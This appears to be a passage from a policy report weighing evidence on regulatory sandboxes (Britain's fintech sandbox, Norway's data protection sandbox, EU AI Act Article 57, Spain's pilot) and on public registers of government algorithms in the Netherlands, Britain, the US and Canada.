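The World Bank also found empty sandboxes in some emerging economies, because there were few fintech firms to apply. The British evidence suggests that a sandbox's effect also depends on how much venture capital is available, since the British sandbox increased investment mostly in that form.

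Suppose the sandbox increases a firm's chance of raising money by half in both Britain and a country that copies it. British firms start from a 6.1% chance per quarter and gain 3.1 points, so 100 firms would complete about 25 more fundraisings over two years (100 firms × 8 quarters × 3.1%). If firms in the other country start from 0.5%, an invented figure, the same proportional increase adds 0.25 points, and 100 firms would complete two more. A regulator in a small economy would probably have no more than ten firms in its sandbox, and the cost of running the scheme does not shrink in proportion.

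Many of these governments hope that sandboxes will bring new financial products to people who have no bank account, rather than attract venture capital. There is some reason to think such products can help. Goo and Heo cite a survey of 3,000 people in Ghana and Egypt in which small loans from fintech firms proved useful for household finances. But the British studies did not measure whether a sandbox leads to more of these loans, and the World Bank's report mostly contains counts of firms and regulators' own opinions.

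### Whether more money for fintech firms helps anyone else

Allen's objection that sandboxes mainly serve the firms in them applies even if Cornelli and colleagues are right about the 15%. Allen argues that the studies do not show whether the new products benefit anyone but the firms, or whether sandboxes have made financial regulation better or worse. One firm in Arizona's sandbox gave people cash in exchange for a share of their future earnings. If the firm raised more money afterwards, it would count as a success in a study like Cornelli and colleagues', whatever happened to its customers. Neither the firms nor the attorney general's office had published test results by 2021, so outsiders could not check how customers had fared.

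Allen also worries that the regulator ends up picking winners. Investors may give an accepted firm money that they would otherwise have given to a rejected one, in which case the country gains nothing overall. Cornelli and colleagues' method depends on this not happening. They argue that a few million pounds more for one start-up would not use up the supply of British venture capital, which came to about £3.8 billion in 2016. That is reasonable for the market as a whole, but less so for the handful of investors who specialise in, say, insurance software. The best reply to this part of the objection is Hellmann and colleagues' finding that other firms in the same industry raised more money, though it may not be strong evidence.

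The broader reply is that capital is a step towards something the public does want, because new firms need money to compete with established banks, and competition can bring cheaper and better services. Cornelli and colleagues make this argument and point to products with many users, such as a budgeting app with over 500,000 customers. They also concede that it was too early to measure any effect on consumers or competition, and that a sandbox costs public money. The argument explains why the FCA cares about funding, since Parliament gave it a duty to promote competition, but it does not show that consumers are better off.

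Sandboxes might also benefit the public by teaching regulators, a benefit that studies of fundraising cannot detect. In 2026 the FCA ran a special group for firms that intended to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the pound. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that the FCA picked four firms from 20 applicants and used them to see how its proposed rules would work in practice. Such a test can reveal faults in a rule before it applies to the whole market.

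Allen doubts how much regulators learn this way. The firms in a sandbox are not typical of those that the rules will eventually cover, and officials who work closely with them for months may come to share their views. Firms that hope to issue stablecoins have a stake in how strict the rules are. Confidentiality also limits what other regulators can learn. The FCA promises to keep firms' proposals confidential and shares information outside the organisation only with the firms' consent or when the law requires it. A foreign government can therefore copy the FCA's application form much more easily than it can learn the test results.

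Allen concludes that it would be foolhardy to rush into AI sandboxes that roll back legal protections. The argument is strongest against schemes like Arizona's, which mainly offer firms a waiver from the rules. It is weaker against a regulator that keeps the rules in place and helps firms follow them, though someone still has to show that the public gets something for the cost.

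## Sandboxes for AI and data protection

In many AI sandboxes, the regulator gives advice but waives no rules, so Allen's warning about rolling back legal protections applies less to them than to Arizona's scheme. The British funding studies are also a poor guide to these sandboxes, because a fintech firm can leave the British sandbox with a licence and perhaps a better reputation among investors. A hospital that takes an algorithm to a data protection authority gets neither, so it needs another reason to join.

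### Why anyone joins for advice alone

The usual reason for setting up a sandbox is that the law is unclear and mistakes are expensive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data and to use no more than it needs for its purpose. It is often hard to know what this means for an AI system trained on old patient records. Some organisations drop a promising project because they can't tell whether it is lawful.

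Advice from the authority that enforces the law removes some of a firm's legal risk. The advice is worth roughly what the uncertainty costs the firm, just as a waiver is worth roughly what the waived rule costs it. A host country should therefore expect firms to apply to its sandbox if its law is strict, vague and enforced. Few will apply if they don't expect to be fined.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, runs a sandbox. Participants get the ICO's expertise, more confidence that the finished product complies with the law, a reputation for taking privacy seriously and a chance to influence future guidance, but no exemptions.

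### From England to Norway

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, copied the ICO's scheme in one of the better documented transfers in AI governance. For *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) interviewed three Datatilsynet officials and read the sandbox's reports. They found that the authority had been lobbying for a sandbox for some years, partly because of a visit to England and conversations with the ICO. The government included the idea in its 2020 AI strategy, and the sandbox opened that autumn.

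Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy, reports that much of the sandbox's working method came from the ICO. A project normally lasts three to six months. Participants and officials first agree on a few legal questions, then discuss them in three to five workshops and write up the conclusions. Datatilsynet usually assigns a half-time project manager and two other people, such as a lawyer and a technologist.

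The transfer was easier than most because the ICO and Datatilsynet enforce almost the same law. Norway applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The sandbox produces an interpretation of that law, so a method that worked for British officials had a good chance of working for Norwegian ones.

Datatilsynet changed parts of the ICO's model. It made willingness to be open a condition of entry, which is unusual, and it publishes each project's plan and final report. It left out the ICO's practice of choosing priority topics, but the evaluators suggested adopting that too, and in 2024 Datatilsynet gave priority to generative AI.

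Participants get no exemptions, but the sandbox's framework states that the authority does not intend to take corrective action against them while they take part. Officials stress that they could still enforce the law against a participant later.

### Money and applicants

The sandbox's budget grew from 3.0 million kroner in 2020 to 9.0 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022, by which time six ministries were contributing. Most of that growth occurred because the sandbox only opened in autumn 2020 and took its first projects in 2021. A better sign of political support is that the government made the funding permanent from 2023 and widened the scheme from AI to digital technology in general.

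The sandbox's funding totalled 21.2 million kroner over three years, and it had completed ten projects by April 2023, so each project cost about 2.1 million kroner, or somewhat over $200,000. This includes the cost of setting up the scheme and publicising its results, so later projects may be cheaper. The evaluators did not examine whether the scheme was good value.

Demand fell quickly, as Agenda Kaupang's figures for the first four rounds show.

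| Application deadline | Private applicants | Public applicants | Total | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 14 | 11 | 25 | 4 |
| September 2021 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 4 |
| March 2022 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| February 2023 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Datatilsynet attributed the fall in applications to less advertising and a clearer description of the projects it wanted. Many early applicants had also misunderstood what a sandbox was, and some people told the evaluators that the name described the service poorly. The evaluators did not think fewer applications were necessarily a problem, but they warned that six was too few to guarantee a good mix of projects.

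Demand may also have fallen because each published report answers a legal question for every organisation facing it, leaving fewer with a reason to apply. Falling demand would then be a sign of success. But this explanation depends on outsiders reading the reports, and the evaluators found little evidence that many did.

The sandbox had run 16 projects by the end of 2024. Paul and Åm count nine that were explicitly about public services or administration and four more that touched on them. Officials told them this focus on the public sector was unintended. Paul and Åm attribute it to Norway having large public bodies with the staff and experience to make good partners, and to Datatilsynet preferring mature projects with a clear public value.

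Private applicants outnumbered public ones by 41 to 22 in the first four rounds, so the public-sector emphasis probably comes more from how Datatilsynet chose projects than from who applied. Part of the mismatch arises because private firms can bring tools meant for public offices, as the software company Simplifai did with one that files and archives official email. Still, a country with weaker public bodies could copy the Norwegian selection criteria and find few projects that meet them.

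### A university tests Copilot

In one of the 2024 projects, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted to know whether public bodies could lawfully use M365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The project team mapped 15 typical administrative processes and picked three uses that other public bodies would recognise: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. Fifteen employees then got full access to the assistant, which could read every document and email that the employees themselves could read.

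The employees carefully tidied their files first, but problems still came up. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of illness, Copilot would process that student's health data, even though people who wrote to the employees had not agreed to this. Copilot could also create new sensitive information, for example by assessing how people in a meeting felt. Datatilsynet recommended that organisations map their data, assess the privacy consequences and set clear limits on the tasks they give to the assistant. NTNU decided against fully deploying Copilot.

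A study that measures money raised, like Cornelli and colleagues', would not count this as a success. For a data protection authority it may be one of the best results available, because the university found the problems with 15 users rather than thousands. But without the sandbox, NTNU might have run its own trial and reached the same decision.

The law was a more direct obstacle for other projects. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need a follow-up meeting, and Datatilsynet concluded that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis for training the system on people's records. The Norwegian Police University College was developing PrevBOT, a tool to detect adults grooming children in online chats. Datatilsynet found no legal basis for training it on live chats and an insufficient one for training it on old criminal cases.

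In NAV's case, officials then recommended changing the law so that the project could go ahead. Paul and Åm see a conflict of roles, since the authority that enforces data protection rules was treating those rules as an obstacle to innovation. Arguably, an agency that finds a gap in the law ought to tell the ministry, and parliament would still decide. But the public might expect its privacy regulator to be the body least likely to ask for wider use of welfare records.

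### The conditions officials named

The officials whom Paul and Åm interviewed thought the choice of projects mattered most. They looked for legal questions that many organisations shared, which one official described as "helping many by helping one". They also mixed mature projects, where they could examine real data flows, with early ones, whose design could still change. At the first meeting they narrowed each project to a few questions that a small team could answer.

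Trust was another condition, because participants had to talk openly with the authority that could later punish them about plans that might be unlawful. One official thought Norwegians' general trust in the public sector made this easier. Foreign colleagues often asked why a business would join a sandbox that offered no exemptions and published its findings.

That trust is not universal even in Norway. One sandbox participant told the evaluators that larger companies could be wary of talking to Datatilsynet, and outside experts thought many technology firms saw the GDPR mainly as a barrier. A country where companies expect a regulator to use what they disclose against them would need a substitute for trust, such as a legal promise about how officials may use that information.

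The officials' own reputation was probably also a condition, though they did not list it. In 2020 Datatilsynet banned the government's Covid contact-tracing app. Participants told the evaluators that its assessments carried more weight than a private lawyer's, and one said that without such clarification it would have been very risky to develop a product in a legal grey area. An authority that never enforces anything would spend as long writing such advice, but the advice would be much less useful to participants.

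The work also takes officials away from enforcement. In 2023, Datatilsynet had 68 staff and received more than 4,200 new cases. One official said the authority sometimes had to postpone enforcement cases to run the sandbox, even though the ministries funded the sandbox separately. Some lawyers disliked giving advice they weren't completely sure of, and some project managers did not want to lead a second project.

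### What the two studies could not show

Agenda Kaupang rightly asked whether the sandbox had effects that would not have happened without it. It used documents and 25 interviews: two with Datatilsynet staff, six with participants, 13 with outside experts and others, and four with the funding ministries. The participants were very satisfied. They valued having a critical partner, and one was very unsure whether their organisation would have dared to take the risk without Datatilsynet. Agenda Kaupang concluded that participants were unlikely to have got the same benefits elsewhere.

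This conclusion rests mostly on the opinions of people who had been selected to receive free help, some of whom said that lawyers could have done part of the work. Datatilsynet had turned down 50 applications. For a better comparison, the evaluators could have asked those applicants whether their projects went ahead, and whether they found legal advice elsewhere or gave up. The two groups would have differed from the start, because Datatilsynet chose the projects it thought most suitable, but even a rough comparison would have been informative.

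The ministries thought the sandbox had largely met its aims. This was an easy standard to meet, because they had known little about sandboxes beforehand and had deliberately set few specific expectations, partly to respect Datatilsynet's independence.

The evaluators found weaker results among those outside the sandbox. Subscribers to its newsletter rose from 115 in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, but outside experts thought the material mainly reached people who already followed data protection closely. Reviewers with technical expertise found some of the reports useful and others superficial. Datatilsynet did little to measure who used the reports, which is a serious gap if the sandbox is meant to help many organisations by helping one.

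Paul and Åm instead asked how officials understood their new role, so their study did not measure effects. The officials hoped that what they learned would improve inspections but gave no examples of this happening. They were also frustrated that their involvement stopped when a project ended. They had recommended a clear legal basis for NAV's system, and as far as Paul and Åm could tell, nobody had acted on the recommendation.

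Norway therefore copied the measure successfully in the sense that the sandbox opened, attracted suitable projects, satisfied participants and won permanent funding. It also gave several organisations a clear answer on whether their plans were lawful. We can't tell whether Norwegian AI systems now treat personal data better than they otherwise would, so the Norwegian example doesn't give other governments evidence of that benefit.

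### The EU made sandboxes compulsory first

The European Commission proposed AI sandboxes in April 2021, weeks after Norway's first four projects had started. By the time the AI Act became law in 2024, legislators could have read the Norwegian evaluation and the first studies of British fintech funding. Neither could show whether a sandbox would help companies meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because those requirements did not exist yet.

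The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, an overview of member states' plans by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also misreports some of the British evidence. The industry's before-and-after estimate was that firms' investment rose 6.6-fold, but the overview presents this as 6.6 times more than their peers received. Such a gap between firms and their peers would be much stronger evidence if it were true. An official who read only the overview would expect far more from a sandbox than the careful British studies support.

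### What Article 57 offers and leaves out

The sandbox rules are mainly in Article 57 of the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter VI* reproduces them as amended in 2026. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which gives guidance while the company develops and tests its system, sometimes in real-world conditions. At the end, the authority writes a report on what was done and learned and, on request, certifies the activities the company completed successfully.

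Sandbox reports have some practical value, though much less than an approval would. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The bodies that carry out these assessments must take the reports "positively into account" and speed up their procedures to a reasonable extent.

A company that keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act. It is protected from fines under other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on it. A company with an AI tool for sorting job applications could therefore do everything the AI supervisor asked and still be fined under the GDPR if the data protection authority wasn't involved.

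Participants remain fully liable for any damage their experiments do to other people. If the job tool unlawfully rejected an applicant, the applicant could still sue. The authority keeps all its powers and can suspend or end a test if it can't reduce a serious risk any other way.

Critics disagree about how much protection this leaves. Paul and Åm cite the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, who argues that testing high-risk systems on real people without strict enforcement would in practice exempt companies from the rules. The counterargument is that liability and the power to stop a test remain, and that a company loses its protection if it ignores the guidance. These safeguards depend heavily on how closely officials monitor the test. A regulator with two employees who visit once a month may not notice a problem in time to suspend it.

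The Act also handles openness differently from Norway. The public can read a sandbox report only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. Confidentiality may persuade more companies to join, but it reduces the benefit to everyone else. Norwegian officials thought the EU's sandboxes would be more secretive than theirs. National authorities must at least publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering results, incidents and lessons. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so many countries will publish nothing until 2028.

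### Delay, and how many now operate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It confirmed that the sandbox deadline would move to 2 August 2027 and allowed the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under EU safety law. The preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

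Under the new dates, a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day gives companies four months before the first high-risk rules apply. Norwegian projects took three to six months after officials chose them, so many companies that enter in the autumn of 2027 will finish too late to prepare for the rules.

Nobody can be fined for breaking the high-risk rules until they apply, so protection from fines gives companies little reason to join a sandbox now. Any company that joins before then probably wants the advice, as in Norway.

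The number of sandboxes in operation is unclear. According to Marcelin, Ahern found in August 2025 that, besides Spain, five countries were setting one up, four intended to and 16 had announced no plans. The Regulatory Review still counted only one in operation in May 2026. If that one was Spain's, which closed the following month, the EU may have no sandbox operating under the Act until Spain opens a new round.

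The Future of Life Institute's overview also counts Denmark's sandbox as operational. Like the Datasphere Initiative's broader map, the overview probably includes sandboxes that accept AI projects but don't do everything Article 57 requires.

### Staff, coordination and something to offer

Most member states face the same three difficulties. The first is capacity, because an authority needs people who understand both the law and machine learning. Norway's evaluators found that even a respected authority lacked technical expertise and that some participants knew more about the technology than the officials advising them. Article 57 requires member states to provide "sufficient resources" but gives no figure.

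Coordination is harder under the AI Act than it was in Norway, where one authority enforced the law that mattered most. An AI system for hospitals may involve an AI supervisor, a data protection authority and a medical regulator, and the company needs consistent answers from all of them. Countries may also interpret the Act differently. Marcelin warns that companies could choose the least strict sandbox, which would make enforcement uneven.

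The Commission is meant to reduce these differences with detailed rules. Its December 2025 draft would set common arrangements for establishing, running and supervising every sandbox under Article 57. The EU's data protection supervisor commented on the draft in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). Countries that began earlier had to design their schemes without such rules.

The last difficulty is attracting companies, since joining is voluntary. A company gives up staff time and shows its system's faults to an authority that can stop the test. In return it gets advice, protection from fines that may be unlikely anyway, and some help with conformity assessment. When the offer is too weak, a sandbox can stay empty, as in Wyoming and Kentucky. The risk that companies won't apply anywhere may be greater than the risk that they will shop around for a lenient regulator.

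### Spain's pilot

Spain has gone furthest in testing the EU model. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that the scheme received 44 applications, including some from small firms and start-ups. Of the 12 systems that entered, 11 had finished when the pilot closed on 12 June 2026. Participants received training and advice on their legal duties, analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked whether the systems complied with the EU AI Act.

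Uptake was good, considering that the rules were not yet in force and the scheme could offer no relief from them. Companies probably joined to understand the high-risk requirements early. That motive will be weaker in a country that opens its sandbox after other authorities have published plenty of guidance.

The more useful result for other countries is the set of 16 guides that the Spanish supervisor developed and improved during the pilot. They explain how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which also apply to a Danish or Portuguese company because every member state applies the same Act. Shared legal requirements also helped the ICO's method work in Norway. A small member state could gain much of the benefit of Spain's pilot by translating the guides, although its own authority might interpret the Act differently.

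The ministry's announcement is much less informative about whether the pilot improved the systems. It gives the number that finished (eleven), but not how many had failed a requirement at the start, what the companies changed or how much it cost them. Spain presumably knows at least how many failed, since the third phase involved checking each system against the Act. A later government would learn more from an anonymised list of failures and fixes than from the number of graduates.

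Spain plans further rounds under an AI bill that its cabinet approved in May 2026. The bill would let supervisors open sandboxes in their own sectors and would require the authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part. That requirement responds to the coordination problem, though it also makes every meeting larger.

### Countries with little AI law to relax

Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have used or planned sandboxes, and none of them had a general AI law when they began. Their regulators therefore couldn't attract AI companies by waiving or explaining AI rules. A sandbox could still help officials learn what kind of rules they needed.

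Colombia and Brazil are the closest to Norway because in both countries the data protection authority took the lead and already had a general privacy law to interpret. Colombia's sandbox covered AI projects that build in privacy from the design stage. Brazil's authority consulted the public on its pilot in 2023 and made algorithmic transparency a central topic. Norway's experience is relevant to both, provided Colombian and Brazilian companies take their data protection authorities seriously.

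Since 2016, Mauritius has instead offered a sandbox licence for business activities that existing law does not cover. The licence gives companies permission that no other rule provides. The British evidence on investors might apply here, since a licence can reassure people deciding whether to invest in an unfamiliar business, but Norway's experience with advice probably doesn't.

The best-established sandboxes in Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand come from financial regulation. Mexico's 2018 fintech law lets firms test new financial models under a temporary authorisation. AI companies can use such schemes only if they have a financial product, so a health ministry that wanted to learn about diagnostic software would need to set up a different one.

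Learning is a reasonable aim for these countries, but claims of it are hard to check. A foreign government can look for a rule, a guide or a refusal that followed from the tests. It should also ask who has the job of acting on what officials learn. Norway had a strong regulator, willing participants and a detailed report on NAV's system, but the legal change the report recommended still had not happened when Paul and Åm finished their study. Where a sandbox is supposed to produce a country's first AI rules, a ministry or parliament ready to write them is a support factor.

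## Public registers of government algorithms

An algorithm register looks like the easiest AI governance measure to copy, because firms don't have to apply and parliament doesn't have to waive any rules. Many governments have set one up. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites counts of 69 active registers worldwide in 2024 and 34 in the EU. Few governments require their departments to keep one, though. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a compulsory list of those uses, and ten had an optional one.

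### What has to happen for a register to work

Officials have to find the systems their organisation uses, describe them accurately and update the descriptions when the systems change. Someone outside the organisation then has to read and understand an entry, and needs a way to get a bad system corrected, such as a complaints procedure, a court or a regulator.

Any of these steps can fail. An official who buys software for benefit claims may not know that it uses an algorithm to rank claimants. The department that runs a system usually also writes its entry, so it has little reason to mention drawbacks. Staff can easily forget to update an entry because the system works just as well if they don't. Few residents have the time or expertise to read entries, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) argues that registers can't provide meaningful accountability until their designers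 know who the readers are and what they need. A register also gives no new powers to a reader who finds a fault.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose officials list 60% of their systems, 30% of those entries have enough detail to reveal a fault, a qualified person reads a tenth of the detailed entries, and half of those readers can get a fault corrected. The share of faulty systems that the register corrects is

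0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9%

A law requiring officials to list every system would raise this share to 1.5%. Paying auditors to read half of the detailed entries would raise it to 4.5%, even without such a law. Governments mostly publish the number of entries, which is evidence only about the share of systems listed (60%).

### The first city registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) gave the 2020 date within a year of the launch, as do Peljto and colleagues. *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government website Digital Government, dates Amsterdam's register to 2019.

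The registers began small. In 2021 Amsterdam listed three algorithms: one for checking parked cars, one for sorting complaints about public spaces, and one for estimating the chance that someone was illegally renting out a home to holidaymakers. Helsinki listed five, mostly chatbots. Amsterdam also took two other entries off its main list that year, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why. One was an experiment with recognising people by their walk to check whether they kept their distance during the pandemic.

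Researchers have since written much less about Helsinki's register than about the Dutch ones, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of it. Its software has spread to Scotland, whose national register runs on the platform that Helsinki and Amsterdam used.

### A scandal and a national register

The Dutch national register grew out of a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The interior ministry told parliament that it launched the register partly in response to a parliamentary motion (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Its letter dates the launch to early 2022, but Peljto and colleagues give December 2022, which fits better with the data protection regulator's statement that entries date from early 2023.

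Parliament then complained in several more motions that the register was filling too slowly. If a country copies the Dutch website without having had such a scandal, its parliament may not keep asking about the register.

Officials got help as well as pressure to register their algorithms. The ministry, which could draw on Amsterdam's experience from the start, provided a template with sections for general information, responsible use, how the algorithm works and details about the entry itself. It also tries to make sure that ordinary people can understand the entries. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published eight tools for organisations starting to register. In January 2025 Amsterdam merged its own register into the national one, which reduced the city's costs.

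The Dutch template has no separate field for the data used to train a system. A competing template, which nine cities developed through the Eurocities network, requires one and also includes a question about how people can object to a decision. But its use is voluntary, so a city that dislikes a question can choose not to use the template.

### How full the Dutch register is

In April 2026 the national register had 1,421 entries, up from 675 at the start of 2025, and 507 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The number of organisations overstates participation because it includes some that have published nothing. The dashboard's list of municipalities for June 2026 shows that about 195 of the 342 had published something, 88 had joined without publishing, and 59 had not joined. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published an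 entry.

Participation is improving, but organisations differ greatly in how much they register. In July 2025, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the regulator, issued *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve*, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries, while most municipalities that had published anything had fewer than ten. A foreign official who visited only Amsterdam would be misled, much like someone who judged Opower's letters by its first ten sites. The regulator has since attributed the gap to smaller organisations' limited capacity, so a host country with many small municipalities should expect the same problem.

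Comparing a register with an outside list can give some idea of how many systems the register misses. Das and Guha did this for national registers using Public Sector Tech Watch, an EU-wide collection of AI uses in government, and checked by hand which systems appeared in both.

| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in EU-wide collection | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
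| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |

If the Dutch register were nearly complete, it would contain most of the 168 Dutch systems in the EU-wide collection, but Das and Guha could confirm only nine. They warn that this doesn't prove the others are missing. The two lists may use different names for the same system, and about 40% of the EU-wide collection consists of pilots, which a national register might leave out. The Norwegian figure may be high because the collection's compilers copied from Norway's list. Still, the comparison doesn't support treating the Dutch or British register as a full count.

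### What the entries contain

*Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities, summarises a check by the government's own audit service of 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Officials almost always filled in the administrative fields correctly, such as the name of the organisation, but did much worse on the fields that would help someone judge the system. In the field for weighing advantages against disadvantages, they listed almost only advantages. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

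The auditors also found that systems go missing from the register partly because five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms bought from a supplier. Two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it, so each could assume that the other would. One organisation had avoided some of these problems by naming the people responsible for each algorithm, though this took more work. A host country could copy that arrangement with little work at the start, when its register has few entries.

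### Whether to make registration compulsory

The regulator wants a law requiring government organisations to register their algorithms. It argued in 2025 that the register, with 1,000 entries, was past its pioneering phase and that voluntary registration had left too many gaps. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems will not fill the gaps, because it is mainly for suppliers and excludes simple decision rules that contain no AI but can still stop someone's benefits.

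The Dutch parliament had voted for a compulsory register, and the government once expected to introduce it no earlier than 2024. The government changed its mind after a study concluded that a legal duty to register would cause delay, cost a lot and require expensive supervision, according to an internal note it released (Dutch government, 2025). In September 2025 the interior ministry told parliament that a duty was not yet appropriate. Central government departments had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of that year, and the ministry planned to turn its guidance on responsible algorithms, the *Algoritmekader*, into an auditable standard.

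The 2026 audits weaken the case for that plan. Six of the eight central government organisations that the auditors examined barely knew about the *Algoritmekader*, and staff who built and ran algorithms found it too complex. The government had chosen auditable guidance over a legal duty, but most of these organisations were not using the guidance.

Experience in the United States suggests that a duty to publish would solve only part of the problem. An executive order and an act of Congress require federal agencies to list their uses of AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks these lists over three years. The number of entries rose from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, and agencies left fewer required answers blank. But earlier reviews had found that roughly half or more of agencies had not published their lists, and that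 15 of 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

When agencies must answer more questions about risky systems, the definition of "risky" also matters more. In 2025 agencies had to report impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses. Of 272 uses agencies had classed as affecting people's rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the new category a year later, so agencies no longer had to answer those questions about them. Most entries gave no reason or used a stock sentence. Agencies may have reclassified these uses honestly under the revised rule, but outsiders cannot check.

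Outsiders also have trouble following a system from year to year because the American lists have no permanent identification numbers. Das and colleagues used computer matching and manual checks, and could link 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 to an entry from 2025. The other systems may have ended, merged or changed their names. A country starting a register can avoid this problem by giving each system a permanent number and keeping old versions of its entry.

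### Britain's transparency standard

The United Kingdom launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 as a voluntary template. Public bodies write a short summary for the general public and a longer description for journalists, campaigners and other officials. By July 2022 the pilot had produced four records.

In *Algorithmic transparency*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells read all four in full to see what an outsider could learn from them. One record described a tool that suggests related pages on the government's main website. Staff had previously chosen links by hand for about 2,000 of some 600,000 pages. With the tool, almost every page had automatic links, and staff corrected only two or three pages a month. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that so few corrections could mean either that the links were good or that nobody was checking them.

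Another record covered a tool that the data protection authority uses to answer emails about changes of address. The authority treated mistakes as harmless because people whose emails the tool misread would get a standard acknowledgement. Sanchez-Graells noticed that it had not considered people who asked about something else and received instructions for changing an address. A careful reader could therefore find weaknesses in the authority's analysis from the record alone, which suggests that good templates can work. Sanchez-Graells did not report that anyone changed a tool as a result.

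In February 2024 the government announced that the standard would become mandatory for all central government departments. According to the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each department names one person to find the tools that the standard covers and oversee the records. Most teams take three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, though collecting it from suppliers and getting approval take longer. Departments can withhold sensitive details under rules based on freedom of information law.

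By mid-2026 the repository had 133 records, according to Das and Guha. That is more than 30 times the number in 2022. It is still less than a tenth of the Dutch total, even though Britain has nearly four times the population. The British standard covers fewer systems, because a tool must either influence decisions that affect the public or deal with the public directly. More than half of Dutch entries are in the lowest category, "other algorithms", but the Dutch register also has 694 entries for high-risk or "impactful" systems, about five times the British total.

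Surprisingly, the voluntary Dutch register has many more entries than the partly compulsory British one. This is most likely because hundreds of Dutch municipalities and other local bodies have joined, while Britain's requirement covers only central government, and because the Dutch parliament kept pressing departments for progress. The British records have almost every field filled in, compared with 55% on average in the American inventory.

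### Canada's register and what it is for

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. Government staff, rather than the public, use 86% of the systems. Almost a quarter of entries don't specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to use it or when they should overrule it.

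These are serious gaps if the register is meant to let people challenge decisions. But the Canadian government also wanted it to help departments avoid duplicating work. An official looking for a chatbot to reuse needs to know what it does and which department built it, and the register covers that fairly well. A host government should decide which of these purposes its register will serve before choosing a template, because explaining a system's errors to the people it affects is much harder than listing its name and supplier for colleagues.

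The templates vary a great deal. Das and Guha compared the fields in 16 national and international lists and found that all of them included a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but only the American one had a field for how to appeal, and only two had fields for risks. (These counts may be a little low, since the first British records did discuss risks and appeals.) Chile's and Colombia's lists were the most alike, sharing 85% of the fields that either uses. Lists that governments adopted within two years of each other were not significantly more alike than lists adopted further apart in time. Governments may have borrowed the idea of a register, but they don't seem to have settled on one form, so a result from one country's register is weak evidence about another's.

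### Can a register take the place of control?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in a 2020 editorial. He thought the registers presented AI as an ordinary public utility, and that the cities could easily add more systems to them later. He also argued that officials would behave better simply because someone might be watching.

Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied that this was too generous to a short, voluntary list. The most harmful uses of algorithms, in welfare and policing, were missing, and political pressures made it unlikely that officials would add them. A list of harmless systems could convince people that the government had its algorithms under control when it did not. They called this "ethics theater", comparing it to security checks that reassure passengers without stopping attackers. It resembles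 symbolic adoption, although they say that Amsterdam's staff were honest about the register's limits. They also objected that registration comes after the decision to use an algorithm, when it is too late to ask whether the city needs one.

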